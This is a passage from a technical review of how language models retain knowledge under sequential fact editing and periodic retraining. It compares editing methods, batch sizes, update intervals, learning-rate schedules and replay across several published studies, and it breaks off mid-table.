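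The locality scores are low partly because the test requires the reference answer to be the model's top prediction, and an unedited model often fails that test too. On Llama 3, GRACE and SERAC, two editors that leave the original weights untouched, scored only 21.6% on CounterFact. AlphaEdit with the recursive rule scored 20.8%, so it had lost little. Jiang and colleagues used a more lenient test on the same dataset, which only required the model to give the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and an unedited Llama 3 8B scored 89.5%. There is no such baseline for Qwen3-8B, so the damage done by the first 1,000 edits is unknown. The later fall from 11.3% to 8.8% means the model lost about a fifth of the answers it still got right.

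#### What the equivalence depends on

Rounding errors accumulate when the editor applies the recursive rule literally. The fastest version, which updates both the weights and A⁻¹ from their previous values, had a success rate of 81.2% on CounterFact after 10,000 edits. Recalculating the inverse each time raised this to 88.2%. Only a third version, which keeps running totals of kkᵀ and rkᵀ and recalculates the weights from the original model after every edit, matched the joint solution's 91.3%. The table above uses this version's figures. Liu and colleagues report that 10,000 edits on Llama 3 8B took nine hours, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other editors, but that time is for the fastest and least accurate version.

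A developer can add facts to the running totals one at a time, in groups of ten or in groups of a thousand, and the final weights will be the same. The totals also take up the same space however many facts they include. A developer could add each fact as it arrives and calculate new weights only when a new model is due. Under these conditions, the update interval affects how long people wait for a fact but not what the model eventually retains.

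This works only if the keys and errors stay fixed, and some facts change. If the president changes twice, the second edit has the same key as the first but a different value. Least squares then gives roughly the average of the two values, which may correspond to neither answer. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep a record of the outdated fact and subtract it from the totals before adding the new one. Different facts about one person can interfere in a similar way, because the key comes from the last word of the person's name and may be nearly the same whatever the question asks. Liu and colleagues describe interference between such facts as an open problem.

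The equivalence also fails when edits in one layer affect the next. The main experiments treated the five edited layers as five separate problems. MEMIT as originally designed edits the lowest layer first and spreads the correction over the layers above, so each edit changes the keys that later layers receive. The totals stored for those layers then become out of date. Liu and colleagues tested this case on Qwen3-8B with two ways of finding the target values:

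| Method, after 10,000 edits | CounterFact success | CounterFact reworded | ZsRE success | ZsRE reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts together | 92.1 | 50.1 | 91.3 | 85.9 |
| One by one, values from the original model | 89.7 | 48.2 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
| One by one, values from the current model | 93.8 | 48.1 | 98.3 | 89.9 |

The loss with values from the original model was only two or three points. Finding the values on the current model mostly did better than editing all the facts together, possibly because each new value can make up for the effects of previous edits on the layers above. Locality barely changed. The joint solution is optimal only for the objective that defines it, so a sequential method with better targets can beat it.

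### Direct tests of group size

Most developers who use editing will use an existing editor instead of a batch-equivalent one, and group size matters for existing editors. Three papers varied group size directly, and their results seem to conflict.

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made 4,096 CounterFact edits to one layer of Llama 3 8B, using MEMIT and EMMET, a close relative that requires the new facts to match their target values exactly. They divided the edits into groups of 1, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096 and applied the groups in sequence. Groups of 1,024 had the best overall score. A single group of all 4,096 edits had the lowest success rate, although larger groups did less damage to neighbouring facts.

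MEMIT's penalty may explain much of this result. Each new group starts from the current weights, and the formula penalises only movement away from them. If four groups each move the weights one unit in the same direction, their squared penalties add up to 4, while a single group that moves the weights four units incurs a penalty of 16. A single large group is therefore held closer to the original model, so it should write fewer new facts and preserve more existing ones. Yoon and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty only for groups of 1,024. In their tuning runs, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced MEMIT's success from 98% to 44% and raised the score for neighbouring facts from 73% to 87%. The ranking might have been different if they had tuned the penalty separately for each group size.

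In another test, they applied one group of 16 to 4,096 edits to a fresh model, and most scores fell as the group grew. This is weaker evidence about grouping, because the total number of edited facts rose with group size. Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, also report that edits became less effective in larger batches, based on a single run on a three-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits.

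Jiang and colleagues found the opposite trend for MEMIT. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in groups of 200, 100, 50 or 10. Performance got worse as the groups became smaller, with an especially large drop at 10. Even in groups of 100, only 65.7% of MEMIT's edits succeeded, compared with 98.6% on an older model, GPT-J. Llama 3's scores on general language tasks fell to zero between 1,000 and 2,000 edits.

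NSE did much better under the same conditions, with 96.1% success on Llama 3 and almost no loss of fluency. It protects the keys of earlier edits, changes only the most active neurons for each group, and repeats the edit for facts it hasn't yet written well enough. It still did much better than MEMIT when facts were edited in groups of 10. The harm from small groups therefore depends heavily on how the editor handles earlier edits.

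In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues made up to 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and required the model to write its own answers. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one group and much worse as the groups became smaller. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, did best with single edits and deteriorated sharply as groups grew towards 80, the most that fitted in memory. No combination of method and group size reached 30% success at 1,000 edits.

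MEMIT and fine-tuning may combine facts differently. MEMIT first computes a separate value for each fact and then fits them all, while fine-tuning lowers the average loss of the group and can leave individual facts poorly learned. The number of gradient steps may also matter, since each fact in a group of 80 gets less training than a fact edited alone for the same number of steps.

After 1,000 single edits with FT-M, Llama 3 answered 22.9% of the edited questions correctly but scored only 0.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, scored 100% on the unrelated questions. Comparing group sizes only on the new facts would have favoured single edits, despite the loss of nearly everything else the test measured.

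Yang and colleagues also tested MEMIT on five successive groups of 20 edits. Success on the first group started high but fell sharply as MEMIT applied the later groups. The later groups also had lower success right after they were applied, so the model was losing both stability and plasticity within the first 100 edits.

#### Which disagreements remain

| Experiment | Method | Total edits | Group sizes | Best group size |
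|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | MEMIT and EMMET, one layer | 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Jiang and colleagues | MEMIT, several layers | 2,000 | 10 to 200 | 200 |
| Yang and colleagues | MEMIT | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | all together |
| Yang and colleagues | FT-M | up to 1,000 | 1 to 80 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Batch-equivalent rule | 10,000 | 1 and 10,000 | no difference |

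The results for MEMIT are more compatible than they first appear. Yang and colleagues tested groups of up to 1,000 edits, almost the size that Yoon and colleagues found best, and Jiang and colleagues stopped at 200. Below about 1,000 edits, all the evidence favours larger groups. This is expected, because MEMIT's formula protects the facts in the current group but not those in earlier ones.

The contrast between MEMIT and FT-M reflects a difference between the methods, so a group size that suits one cannot be assumed to suit the other.

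Differences in scoring must account for some of the gap between 91.3% success after 10,000 edits and less than 30% after 1,000. Yoon and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A ruined model can pass this test about half the time. ROME scored 64.4% on Llama 3 in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, yet when they asked the model for Darrieux's native language, it produced a string of words such as "Antarctica" and "Munich". Liu and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the new answer must be the top prediction. Yang and colleagues use a stricter one still. In their experiments with separate MEMIT edits on Llama 3, letting the model end its own answer reduced success from 88.6% to 46.1%. The rest of the gap could come from the datasets, the models or the editors, and no experiment has separated their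 effects.

The main unresolved question is whether groups can be too large. Yoon and colleagues got poor results from editing 4,096 facts in one group, while Liu and colleagues got good results from solving for 10,000 facts jointly. But the first experiment edited one layer and the second five, and they used different penalties and tests. An experiment that retuned the penalty for each group size on one model would settle the question.

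Fine-tuning one fact at a time also gave inconsistent results. Liu and colleagues trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into Llama 3, and by the 300th edit the model got none of the edited facts right. FT-M still had some success after 1,000 edits. O'Neill's experiments suggest that the training text could make a large difference, but neither of these comparisons varied it.

### Half a million facts from Wikidata

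The experiments so far used false statements or old trivia questions, and at most 10,000 edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, built from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers compared successive copies of the database between February and July 2024 and turned new or changed entries into 506,035 question–answer pairs, divided into eight time steps of ten days to a month each. The smallest step has 26,790 pairs and the largest 121,754. Before any updates, the five models they studied failed on about 82% of the questions.

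Each time step also has reworded questions, questions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective, and questions about similar facts that should not change. Some questions combine two of the new facts. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, so a model could work out which company makes the product that podcasts are named after.

Thede and colleagues compared editing, fine-tuning and retrieval. For editing, they used ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE. For fine-tuning, they trained small LoRA adapters for ten passes over the data from each time step. For retrieval, they stored the question–answer pairs outside the model and added the two most similar pairs to each prompt.

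ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which adds weights to the model, did not collapse, but its accuracy fell steadily and was back to the original model's level within 10,000 updates, less than half of the first time step.

LoRA fine-tuning did better than the editing methods. It learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 updates, but its accuracy then fell to the original model's level and sometimes below it, especially on unrelated facts and two-fact questions. The researchers improved the results by merging the newly trained adapter with the earlier one after each time step, with an interpolation weight of 0.25. Merging slowed learning at the start, but after about 100,000 updates the merged model outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. It forgot very little, and training on later time steps sometimes improved its answers about earlier ones.

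Retrieval was far more accurate than any method that changed the weights. It answered the original questions almost perfectly throughout, and got 78.6% of the reworded questions and 66.2% of the character questions right. The searches at most doubled the time needed for an answer. However, although the store kept every fact intact, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier time steps fell as it grew, because searches increasingly returned irrelevant entries.

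Retrieval found both necessary facts for only about 10% of two-fact questions, probably because these questions don't mention the item that connects the facts. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models often failed to combine them.

These results are strong evidence against using the older editors for a long stream of real updates. They are weaker evidence about grouping, because the comparison changed the whole method, not just the number of facts per round. In this comparison, LoRA trained on tens of thousands of facts per round, with ten passes over them. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, LoRA trained on one fact per round and failed within 300 edits. This contrast suggests fine-tuning may benefit from large groups after all, but the two experiments also used different adapters, data and tests.

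Thede and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or a batch-equivalent editor on their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, so it is not known how well the best editing methods would do on it. AlphaEdit retained most of the 500 facts in ForgetBench on Qwen-2.5, but Liu and colleagues found that it failed after about 2,000 single edits on Llama 3. Their batch-equivalent rule has worked for 10,000 edits, but WikiBigEdit's smallest time step contains 26,790.

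## How the interval between training rounds affects retention

The time steps in WikiBigEdit last from ten days to a month, and a model that trains once per step gets its new facts up to that much late. Its developer could also train it every day or once a year. Lengthening the update interval changes at least five things at once:

| What changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The model goes through fewer update rounds | Earlier facts face fewer occasions for damage |
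| Each round trains on more varied material | The model is less likely to overfit to a single fact |
| The learning rate rises again less often | The weights make fewer large moves after they have settled |
| Each round changes the weights more | Earlier facts may lose more per round |
| New facts wait longer for training | The model answers questions about them wrongly in the meantime |

Splitting training data into chunks can harm a model even if the data distribution stays the same. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) trained networks on a sequence of chunks drawn from the same distribution. The networks still forgot, and chunking accounted for about half of the performance gap between continual learning and training on all the data at once. Methods designed to prevent forgetting did no better on these chunks than plain gradient descent. If language models behave the same way, a longer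 interval between training rounds could help them even when this month's news closely resembles last month's.

### A break-even test

Whether merging rounds helps depends on how fast the damage from one round grows with its size. Suppose one round on g new facts leaves a share ρ(g) of earlier knowledge. If every single-fact round takes the same share, ten of them leave ρ(1)¹⁰. Merging them into one round helps earlier knowledge only if

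ρ(10) > ρ(1)¹⁰

If, for example, each training round on a single fact preserves 98% of the model's earlier knowledge, ten rounds preserve 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%. A single round on all ten facts would preserve more if it destroyed less than 18.3% of that knowledge.

The ten new facts need a separate calculation. On the one-at-a-time schedule, the first goes through nine later rounds and the last through none. If later rounds damage these facts at the same rate as older knowledge, an average of 91.5% survives. The merged round exposes them to no later rounds, so it retains at least as many if it teaches each fact at least 91.5% as well as a separate round would. The poor results of FT-M with large groups show that it may not.

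A longer interval also delays when the model learns new facts. When facts arrive steadily, the average delay is half the interval, or five days for a ten-day interval. If people ask about a piece of news mainly in its first thirty days, the model would miss about a sixth of their questions. A five-day delay hardly matters for facts that people will still ask about in ten years.

The assumption that every round erases the same share of old facts is doubtful. If it were true, retention would keep falling at a steady rate, but average retention levelled off in O'Neill's hundred-round runs with varied examples. The test is therefore most reliable over a few rounds, with ρ measured at the stage of training where the developer has to choose.

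### Why raising the learning rate again causes loss

In a typical training run, the learning rate rises briefly to a peak and then falls, often along a cosine curve. The large early steps change the weights quickly, and the small later steps let them settle. By the start of the next update round, the rate is near its lowest point, where the model would learn slowly, so developers often raise it again. This is called a restart.

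Restarting a cosine learning-rate schedule each month changes which material the small steps use, but doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of learning. If the rate falls almost to zero each time, it averages about half its peak whether the schedule runs once over a year or twelve times. In one long run on shuffled text, the weights settle on a compromise among all the months. With monthly restarts, they settle on January's text, then February's, and each restart disturbs what the previous month's small steps achieved. A restart also brings large steps when the new material is least familiar, which is the riskiest time according to the limit behind FINCH.

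A model that stores a single number shows the effect exactly. Each month supplies a target, and the model moves part of the way towards it:

new value = old value + rate × (target − old value)

The model starts at January's target and makes eleven more updates by December. On the quarterly schedule, it starts at the average of January to March and moves towards the average for each later quarter. These are the shares that two of the months contribute to the final value:

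| Schedule | January's share | December's share |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, rate 0.5 | 0.05% | 50% |
| Quarterly, rate 0.5 | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Monthly, rate 0.25 | 4.2% | 25% |
| Monthly, rate 1/t in month t | 8.3% | 8.3% |

When each monthly update returns to the same learning rate, the weight of old targets decays exponentially. Updating quarterly slows this decay, but halving the learning rate of monthly updates preserves January's targets just as well and gives December's more weight. Researchers who lengthen the interval without changing the learning rate may therefore credit the interval with a benefit that a lower rate would also have provided.

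With a rate of 1/t, the model computes the plain average of all the targets, so their order makes no difference. This is a simple case of a more general result from Sanati and colleagues. They define forgetting as the drift in a learner's predictions when it trains on answers it generated itself, which contain nothing new to it, and prove that a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly does not forget. In their demonstration, an exact Bayesian learner made the same predictions regardless of the order in which it saw four observations, while the predictions from gradient descent depended on the order. The update interval matters for language models because gradient descent only approximates an exact Bayesian learner.

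A drawback of the 1/t rule is that new material would count for only 1% by the hundredth month. Developers face the same trade-off when they lower a language model's peak learning rate from one training round to the next.

### Monthly updates over eleven years

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this over about ten times as many rounds as earlier studies of updating language models over time. It used 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with three billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then went through 113 update rounds, one for each later release, in order. Including the first 110 billion, training used 220 billion tokens in one set of runs, or about 1 billion per round, and 440 billion in the other, or about 2.9 billion per round.

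Li and colleagues tested the model about once a year on web pages it had not trained on. For each month's pages, they took the model's average loss per token and subtracted that of a reference model. They had trained the reference model from scratch on 220 billion tokens spread equally over all the months. A gap of 0.08 means that the updated model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, is about 8% higher than the reference model's. Yearly tests would have missed any temporary drop in performance between them.

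With the smaller budget, Li and colleagues tried several peak learning rates for the monthly restarts. In the original training, the learning rate had peaked at 0.003 and ended at 0.00003.

| Peak learning rate in each round | Gap on earlier months | Gap on the month just trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
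| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Lower peak in each successive round | 0.058 | 0.040 |

Restarting at a peak learning rate of 0.001 nearly tripled the gap on earlier months compared with 0.0001, and also made the model worse at the newest month. Peaks below 0.0001 improved retention, but the model learned less from the new data. The schedule with falling peaks, which roughly follows the 1/t rule, gave the best retention.

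Learning-rate restarts explain only part of the forgetting. When the peak learning rate was 0.00003, no higher than the rate at which the original training ended, restarting hardly raised the rate, yet the gap on earlier months was still 0.060. At a well-chosen peak, removing the restarts closes only about a sixth of the gap.

The benefit of a lower learning rate also took many rounds to appear. Over the first ten months of updates, peak rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 both gave a gap of 0.002 on earlier months. Over the full sequence, the gaps were 0.072 and 0.062, respectively. A developer who chose the rate after a short trial would have seen no reason to prefer the lower one.

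Earlier studies with only two or three large rounds advised raising the learning rate to about its original peak. The best fixed peak in *TiC-LM* was thirty times lower. Li and colleagues suspect this is because their rounds were smaller and more frequent, which fits the one-number example. Comparing intervals fairly therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each one.

The two budgets give some evidence about what happens when each round changes the model more. Tripling the tokens per round reduced the gap on the newest month from 0.027 to −0.011, so the model overtook the reference there, but the gap on earlier months grew from 0.072 to 0.082. More training per round improved the model overall but still left it worse on old pages. The interval was a month in both cases, so the amount of training alone caused this effect.

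#### Replay and retraining from scratch

Changing the learning rate was much less effective than mixing in old pages. These are the results with the larger budget:

| Method | Earlier months | Month just trained | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly restarts to the same peak | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Penalty for moving important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
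| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay and falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal replay of every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Half replay gives the new month half of each round's tokens and divides the rest equally among all earlier months. Equal replay gives every month the same share, so by the last round the newest month supplies less than 1% of the tokens. Equal replay protected old pages slightly better than half replay did, but the model learned much less from the new ones. With the smaller budget, giving just a tenth of the tokens to old pages cut the gap on earlier months from 0.072 to 0.039.

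Another schedule, with a slowly falling learning rate, gave a gap of 0.067 on earlier months, and replacing the schedule with weight averaging gave a gap of 0.063. Penalizing changes from the outputs of the previous month's model had almost no effect, although O'Neill succeeded with a similar penalty.

Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly two years apart, and tested the newest one available at each date. The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. An incrementally updated model, which replayed old data for half of each update and lowered the peak learning rate from one update to the next, used 440 billion, about 2.6 times fewer. It almost matched the retrained models on earlier months. It did better on the newest month because the retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

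How much compute monthly updating saves depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. Updating takes less compute than repeated retraining because each version builds on the one before. But the last of the seven models trained from scratch used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model, so a developer who needed only one model in July 2024 could have used less compute by training it from scratch. When both were limited to 220 billion tokens, the updated model with half replay and falling learning-rate peaks was still 0.025 behind on earlier months.

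The last column shows the effect of staleness. Without replay, the average gap was 0.145 on months the model had not reached yet and 0.082 on months it had already trained on. On average, the later months were about as far ahead of the model as the earlier ones were behind it, so on general web pages, being several years out of date produced a larger gap than several years of forgetting.

Forgetting also matters more for some subjects than others. Half replay reduced the gap on documentation for older versions of NumPy, an established software library, from 0.054 to 0.029. For PyTorch, which appeared in 2016, it increased the gap from −0.020 to 0.020, probably because much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch.

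Some of what the model forgot was probably not factual knowledge. Li and colleagues also measured the loss on proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had stayed the same from one copy to the next. The gap on earlier copies was only 0.026 without replay, compared with 0.082 for web pages in general. The model's performance on a given month's Wikipedia often peaked years after it had trained on that month's crawl. Old web pages differ from new ones in format and style as well as content, and the average loss per token rises when the model becomes less familiar with the old format or style.

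### When older knowledge improves

Continued training on newer web pages can also improve a model's answers to questions about the past. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. They used only pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end. For most of the models, these crawls ran from March 2024 to June 2025. In the main study, each model had one update round, usually on 6 billion tokens.

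The test questions came from Daily Oracle, which turns daily news articles into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Öncel and colleagues report F1, a score between 0 and 1. They average it over the possible answers so that a model gains little by always giving the most common one. They also wrote questions about events that happened after the last crawl, so the training data could not have contained the answers.

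| Model | F1 change, events before the cutoff | F1 change, events after the cutoff | F1 change, events after the last crawl | Older true-or-false answers corrected | Older true-or-false answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 20.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 13.3% | 10.4% |
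| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 7.7% | 10.2% |

Öncel and colleagues count five of the six models as improving on older events, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose gain rounds to zero. Repeating a run could change a score by up to 0.015, so the gain for Llama 3.2 3B is uncertain. The gains for the OLMo and Gemma models are clearly larger than 0.015.

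The models kept most of their general abilities, and each model's average score over thirteen benchmarks stayed within one point of the original. The OLMo models had the largest decline on a single test, about six points on common sense, and also the largest gain on the news questions.

#### Answers that changed from right to wrong

The last two columns of the table are shares of all the older true-or-false questions. Even models that improved overall lost many answers they had previously got right. Öncel and colleagues compared 191 pairs of gains and losses from different models, learning rates and datasets, and found that the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. The line that fits them best is

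share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 2.5 points

On this line, gains exceed losses only when training corrects more than 6.25% of the questions. Gains exceeded losses in 82% of cases. Both gains and losses rose with the learning rate, and at the highest learning rates, losses matched or exceeded gains in four of the five models tested.

Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that learning and forgetting are one process. But guessing could produce much of the same pattern, because the more training changes a model's outputs, the more of its guesses will switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

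Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing shows how large this effect could be. OLMo 2 1B answered 55% of the older true-or-false questions correctly before training and about 62% after. If its guesses at the two times were independent, about 17% of its answers would go from right to wrong by chance (0.45 × 0.38), more than the 12.3% it lost. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was right more often, chance could account for about 7 of the 8.5 percentage points it lost. The correction can subtract too much, but the raw counts don't show how many facts the models lost.

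The counts for OLMo 2 7B are also inconsistent with the paper's table of accuracies. They imply that the model's accuracy on older true-or-false questions rose by 16.7 points, while the table shows a rise from 62% to 69%.

### Whether recrawled pages act as replay

Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on older events mainly to overlap between crawls. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, though the content of some pages had changed. Training on a new crawl would therefore unintentionally repeat much of the model's original training material.

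This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that updating on web crawls causes much less forgetting than updating on entirely new facts. But Öncel and colleagues did not test it by training a model on the same crawls with the revisited pages removed. They argue that a strictly separate dataset is infeasible because most developers keep their training data secret. OLMo 2's training data are public, though, so at least an approximate version of this test should be possible.

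Their other results suggest that overlap does not fully explain the gain. The average gain was 0.027 on events before the cutoff and 0.028 on events after the last crawl. No page in the training data could have reported the later events, so the models must have improved in some more general way, perhaps in judging which statements about the news are plausible. The same improvement could account for much of the gain on older events, even without replay.

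Overlap also did not prevent Gemma 3 1B from forgetting at a high learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00003, its accuracy on older multiple-choice questions went from 38% to 37%, and its accuracy on older true-or-false questions rose from 59% to 63%. At 0.0003, accuracy fell to 33% on the multiple-choice questions and 55% on the true-or-false questions. Both runs used the same pages and repeated the same ones.

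*TiC-LM* provides further evidence against relying on overlap alone. Li and colleagues removed duplicate pages only within each month, so their crawls also contained pages repeated across months, yet models trained without deliberate replay still forgot a good deal. Differences between the two studies could reconcile their results. Li and colleagues used data spanning eleven years, compared with about sixteen months in the other study, and a page from 2013 is presumably less likely to reappear in a 2024 crawl than one from 2023. They also measured the loss on every token, including those unrelated to facts.

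In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed pages that had already appeared in earlier months, clearing the record of past pages every ten months. If repeated pages act as replay, the gaps on earlier material should grow. These are the results for models with half replay:

| Material | Gap on earlier versions, repeats kept | Gap on earlier versions, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy documentation | 0.029 | 0.085 |
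| PyTorch documentation | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Programming questions and answers | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Unchanged Wikipedia passages | 0.017 | 0.014 |

The NumPy result supports the replay explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the gap on current NumPy documentation grew by almost as much, from 0.038 to 0.088. The model had become worse at NumPy altogether. Li and colleagues suggest that removing repeats left too few examples of rarer material such as code. Removing repeats slightly improved results on unchanged Wikipedia passages, where one might expect repetition to help most. All these models also received deliberate replay, which could have hidden some of the benefit of accidental replay.

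Training on recrawled pages probably helps a model retain some knowledge, especially in subjects with little text. A developer who trains on a company's internal documents, or on a feed of news articles that never repeats, cannot count on this effect.

### Direct tests of the interval

Few experiments have varied the interval itself. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) expect continued pretraining and fine-tuning to need fairly infrequent updates, but they give no measurements to support this.

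Sanati and colleagues did vary the training frequency, but in a very different setting, where a small network learned by reinforcement to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The network stored its last 10,000 steps of experience and trained on random samples of 128 of them. In the standard set-up, it updated once every ten steps. By the measure of drift described above, forgetting was high and unstable when the network updated very often or very rarely, and lowest in between. Learning also suffered when updates were rare.

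This explanation depends on the network producing its own training data. Frequent updates keep changing its behaviour, and therefore the experience it collects, while rare updates each have to absorb a large shift in the stored experience. A language model's answers have little influence on next month's news, so frequent updates on news need not cause the same harm. Every update in the experiment also used 128 samples, regardless of the interval. If the runs had a fixed length, waiting longer therefore meant less training. The harm from rare updates may carry over better, because a language model that trains once a year also meets a large change in its material all at once.

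A separate experiment by Sanati and colleagues bears more directly on grouping. A network learned a curve from 40 data points, and larger batches reduced forgetting up to about ten points per batch, where the benefit levelled off. This supports the idea that more varied batches cause less forgetting, although a batch of ten already contained a quarter of the data.

*TiC-LM* includes one comparison between many training rounds and a single round. Li and colleagues took the model trained on May 2013 data and trained it on the other 113 months all at once, which raised its average on 22 general tasks from 48.5 to 49.9. The models trained month by month with the larger budget scored between 48.8 and 50.1, and repeated runs varied by about 0.3. Splitting the data into 113 rounds therefore had little visible effect on general ability when the training method was good. Li and colleagues don't report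 the token budget for the single round, which makes a closer comparison difficult. The tasks are also a poor measure of whether the model still knew the contents of particular months.

#### One round or three

The clearest test for language models is a small experiment by Öncel and colleagues. They divided the web pages from January 2024 to June 2025 into three half-years and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in three successive rounds. A second copy trained on the same pages in one round. These are the F1 scores:

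| Period of the questions | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After one combined round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

The two schedules produced nearly equal scores. The three-round model scored lower on all four sets of questions, but only by 0.002 to 0.009, a smaller difference than rerunning the same training can produce. Its score on the 2020–2023 questions rose in the first round, then fell back to about the original model's score by the third. Öncel and colleagues conclude that repeated updates did not compound forgetting, which is consistent with these scores.

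However, the questions may be poorly suited to detecting forgetting. After the first round, the model had not been trained on any pages from 2025, yet its score for the first half of 2025 had already risen from 0.507 to 0.566, which is 72% of its eventual gain. The scores must therefore depend heavily on something other than knowledge of the events. A model could forget many particular facts from early 2024 and keep this general improvement.

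Three rounds are also too few to rule out a slow loss. If each extra round removed 1% of earlier knowledge, the two extra rounds in the three-round schedule would lower the 2020–2023 score by about 0.01 at most, compared with the combined round. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance in a single run. Over a hundred extra rounds, the same rate of loss would leave only 37% of the earlier knowledge, so the near-tie between one round and three is weak evidence about a model trained weekly for two years.

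## When to retrain on old material

Replay adds old material to an update round, so the training loss covers what the model should keep as well as what it should learn. In *TiC-LM*, it protected old web pages far better than any change to the learning rate. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write the combined loss as

loss on new material + λ × loss on stored old material

where λ sets the strength of the replay. To first order, one gradient step changes the loss on the old material by

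−η × (old gradient · new gradient) − ηλ × (length of old gradient)²

The left-hand term is the side effect of training on new material without replay. Replay adds the right-hand term, which can only lower the loss.

If the model has learned the old material well, the gradient of the loss on that material is close to zero, so replaying it barely changes the weights at first. As training on new material moves the weights, this gradient grows and pulls them back. *Replay on Demand* shows that near the original weights, this pull acts like a penalty on the squared distance moved, weighted towards the directions that most affect the loss on the old material. The developer doesn't have to work out which directions those are.

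The two-fact example shows why coming back to old material works. Writing fact two left fact one at 0.066. Writing both facts again, in the same order and with the same formula, gives these readings:

| Passes over both facts | Fact one (target 1) | Fact two (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | −0.860 |
| 2 | 0.561 | −0.941 |
| 3 | 0.797 | −0.973 |

Further passes converge on the row (1, −2), which stores both facts exactly. This is the 1995 argument for interleaving in miniature.

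The examples a developer stores limit what replay can protect. Developers commonly keep a small sample, such as 2% of the examples from each earlier task, or 20 from a task with 1,000. Twenty examples may be enough to restore a model's ability to classify news stories, but they can't cover 1,000 unrelated facts. A sample can restore access to facts that are still in the weights, as in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but not facts that training has erased.

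The replay interval is the amount of training between reviews of old material, and it can be much shorter than the update interval. A developer who updates a model monthly could mix old text into every gradient step, or pause five times during the month's training to review it. The four methods below all schedule replay within update rounds, and their experiments did not vary how often the rounds took place.

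### Measuring time by the movement of the weights

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) schedules reviews of old material by how far the weights have moved. After each gradient step, the software adds the length of the weight change to a running total. The total over the first 24 steps of a task defines one "model day". Reviews take place when the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 model days, and the count restarts with each new task. If the steps shrink to half their initial length, a model day takes 48 steps.

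In each review, the model makes two passes over the stored examples. A penalty pulls the weights toward their values at the end of the previous task, and it grows when recent steps have been unusually large.

Feng and colleagues tested models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights, mostly with LoRA, on sequences of text classification and instruction-following tasks. After 15 instruction tasks, Qwen3-0.6B scored an average of 42.1 with FOREVER, 34.7 with replay at fixed intervals and 8.2 with no replay. Training on all the tasks together gave 48.2.

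Timing accounts for only part of the 7.4-point gain over fixed intervals. In a separate test on one task order, Feng and colleagues kept the amount of replay the same and changed only the spacing:

| Reviews, in model days | Final average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15… | 42.5 | −2.8 |
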